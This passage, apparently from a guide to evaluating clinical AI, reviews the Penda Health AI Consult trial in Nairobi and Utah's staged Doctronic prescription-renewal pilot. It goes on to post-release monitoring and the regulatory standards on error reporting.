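A silent trial can't show how clinicians will react. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied clinicians' reactions at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check each visit in the background. It showed a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate ones, and a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge.

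Penda introduced the tool in stages. Staff first audited 100 uses of an earlier version and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could rate. By the rule of three, up to 3% of its advice could still have been harmful, or about 30 of the chain's more than 1,000 daily visits. Staff then tried to make the new version fail before clinicians used it. From January to April 2025, Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and ran it for the rest without showing them its advice.

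The study reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups in its flow diagram add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%. Errors were still common with the tool, so it works as an extra check but doesn't prove that a visit was safe.

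The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult also prompted clinicians to fill gaps in them. Better record-keeping may therefore explain some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, where errors fell most. When Penda phoned patients about eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

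Penda's managers tracked how often a visit ended with a red warning unresolved, which they called the "left in red" rate. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower for clinicians who could see the warnings than for the silent half, who could not, so those who saw the warnings were mostly ignoring them. Penda then coached clinicians and showed each one how they ranked against colleagues, and the rate fell substantially. A system can therefore pass every test on old records and still have little effect in a clinic until someone checks how staff use it.

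Rewarding a low rate on that measure could encourage clinicians to accept wrong advice, because following a false alarm also clears the red warning. Penda's managers had reviewed the warnings and found most of them sound, which reduces this concern. A tester could track the problem directly by having a second clinician judge a sample of the decisions that changed after a warning.

Korom and colleagues found no case in the patient safety reports where the tool's advice caused harm. These reports include only harm that somebody noticed and linked to the tool, so they can miss the kind of harmful advice that physicians found in the Kenyan record review described earlier.

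### Utah's staged release

Utah lets Doctronic's system take over a physician's decision in steps. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
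| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All others | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The contract lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it has no pass marks, so it's unclear which results would keep the program in phase one. Even if none of the first 250 patients had a serious error, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients with no serious errors, the upper limit would be 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. In phase three, a single dangerous renewal would have at most a one in ten chance of being in the monthly sample.

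Doctronic's founders have described the plan differently. Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and a random 10% after that. In the Fierce Healthcare article, the second phase also samples only 10% of cases. The contract allows written amendments, so the plan may have changed.

Results from the first five months appear in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It sent the other 28% to a physician, who considered this appropriate in 69% of cases and too cautious in 31%. If these percentages cover all requests, 100 of them would look like this:

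| Physician's view | AI: renew | AI: send to a physician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal is appropriate | 65.5 | 8.7 | 74.2 |
| More information or a physician needed | 6.5 | 19.3 | 25.8 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The 91% is a column percentage, and it looks reassuring partly because most requests are routine. The bottom row matters more for safety. Of the 25.8 requests that the physician thought needed more, the AI would have renewed 6.5, or about one in four.

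A second physician then reviewed the recommendations the first had questioned. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the 91% to 97% and lowers the one in four to about one in ten. As with the myeloma records, this correction can only improve the score. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each request from the information its AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known that anything was missing.

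The American College of Physicians warned in June that renewing a prescription may require checking new symptoms, laboratory results and other illnesses. Utah lets the AI renew apixaban, for example. A patient who weighs 58 kg qualifies for the lower dose on turning 80, so a prescription that was right a year earlier can be too strong.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the program. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. The state did not yet have solid evidence about benefits. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, adds that an independent evaluation has begun and that the program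 has dropped one drug from its list.

The program was still in phase one after seven months, so these results come from few patients. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests, since physicians found some of its referrals too cautious. This would move cases from the right column of the table to the left. Some would be the 8.7 needless referrals, but others might be among the 19.3 that needed a physician. The company should therefore treat such a change as a new version and test it again.

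Other companies in Utah are going beyond renewals. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it is one of three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review. A first prescription doesn't rest on an earlier decision by a doctor, so evidence from renewals is of little use in judging its safety.

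### Monitoring after release

The error profile can change after release if developers update the model, guidelines change or a different group of patients starts using the system. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget summarises, warns that a company may make large changes to a tool after a hospital has adopted it, and that these changes may get less scrutiny than the original tool did.

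Serious errors are hard to monitor because they are rare. In the hypothetical clinic with 200 heart failure patients a year, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% means six missed cases instead of two, which could easily be chance. The clinic would do better to count the patients whom the system labelled as having pneumonia and who were diagnosed with heart failure within 30 days, and to review each of these cases without waiting for a trend.

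The clinic should also review a random sample of answers that nobody questioned, because an error that everyone accepted won't show up in complaints or referrals. It can then add the new cases to the same confusion matrix and record which version of the system handled each one. The clinic should state in the hazard log, in advance, what would make it switch the system off and who can do so.

### What the rules and reporting standards ask for

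Legal rules decide whether a company may sell or use a system. Reporting guidelines only tell researchers what to publish.

| Rule or guideline | What it asks about errors | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, the international standard on risk in medical devices | Identify hazards, reduce the risks, check that remedies create no new ones, and keep monitoring | How much risk is acceptable |
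| DCB0129 and DCB0160, safety standards for health software in England | A hazard log, a written safety case and a clinician responsible for safety | Error rates and numbers of test cases |
| EU medical device law | Stricter checks where wrong information could cause worse harm, and monitoring after sale | Which error tables to publish |
| EU AI Act | Testing against thresholds set beforehand, and human oversight that allows for over-reliance on AI | The thresholds |
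| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Margins of error and results for subgroups | A general pass mark |
| STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy | A table of the system's results against the reference answers | Whether the results are good enough |
| DECIDE-AI, for early trials in live care | The frequency, causes and effects of significant errors, and how far users agreed with the system | How many errors should stop a trial |
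| TRIPOD-LLM, for studies of language models in health care | How the researchers judged the model's output, and who judged it | Which errors matter most |

The AI Act's requirements for medical devices do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

ISO 14971 and the English standards come closest to the method described here, but a company can follow them and still choose a lenient limit. A reviewer should therefore ask for the limits, the date the company set them, and the finished log.

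American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. In its guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA asks developers to give clinicians enough information for that review. The guidance doesn't cover how often clinicians catch a wrong recommendation. In the skin cancer study, they reached the right answer in only a third of the cases where the recommendation was wrong.

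The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. Some experts told Perrone that Doctronic's system falls under the FDA's authority. The company's executives regard the system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.
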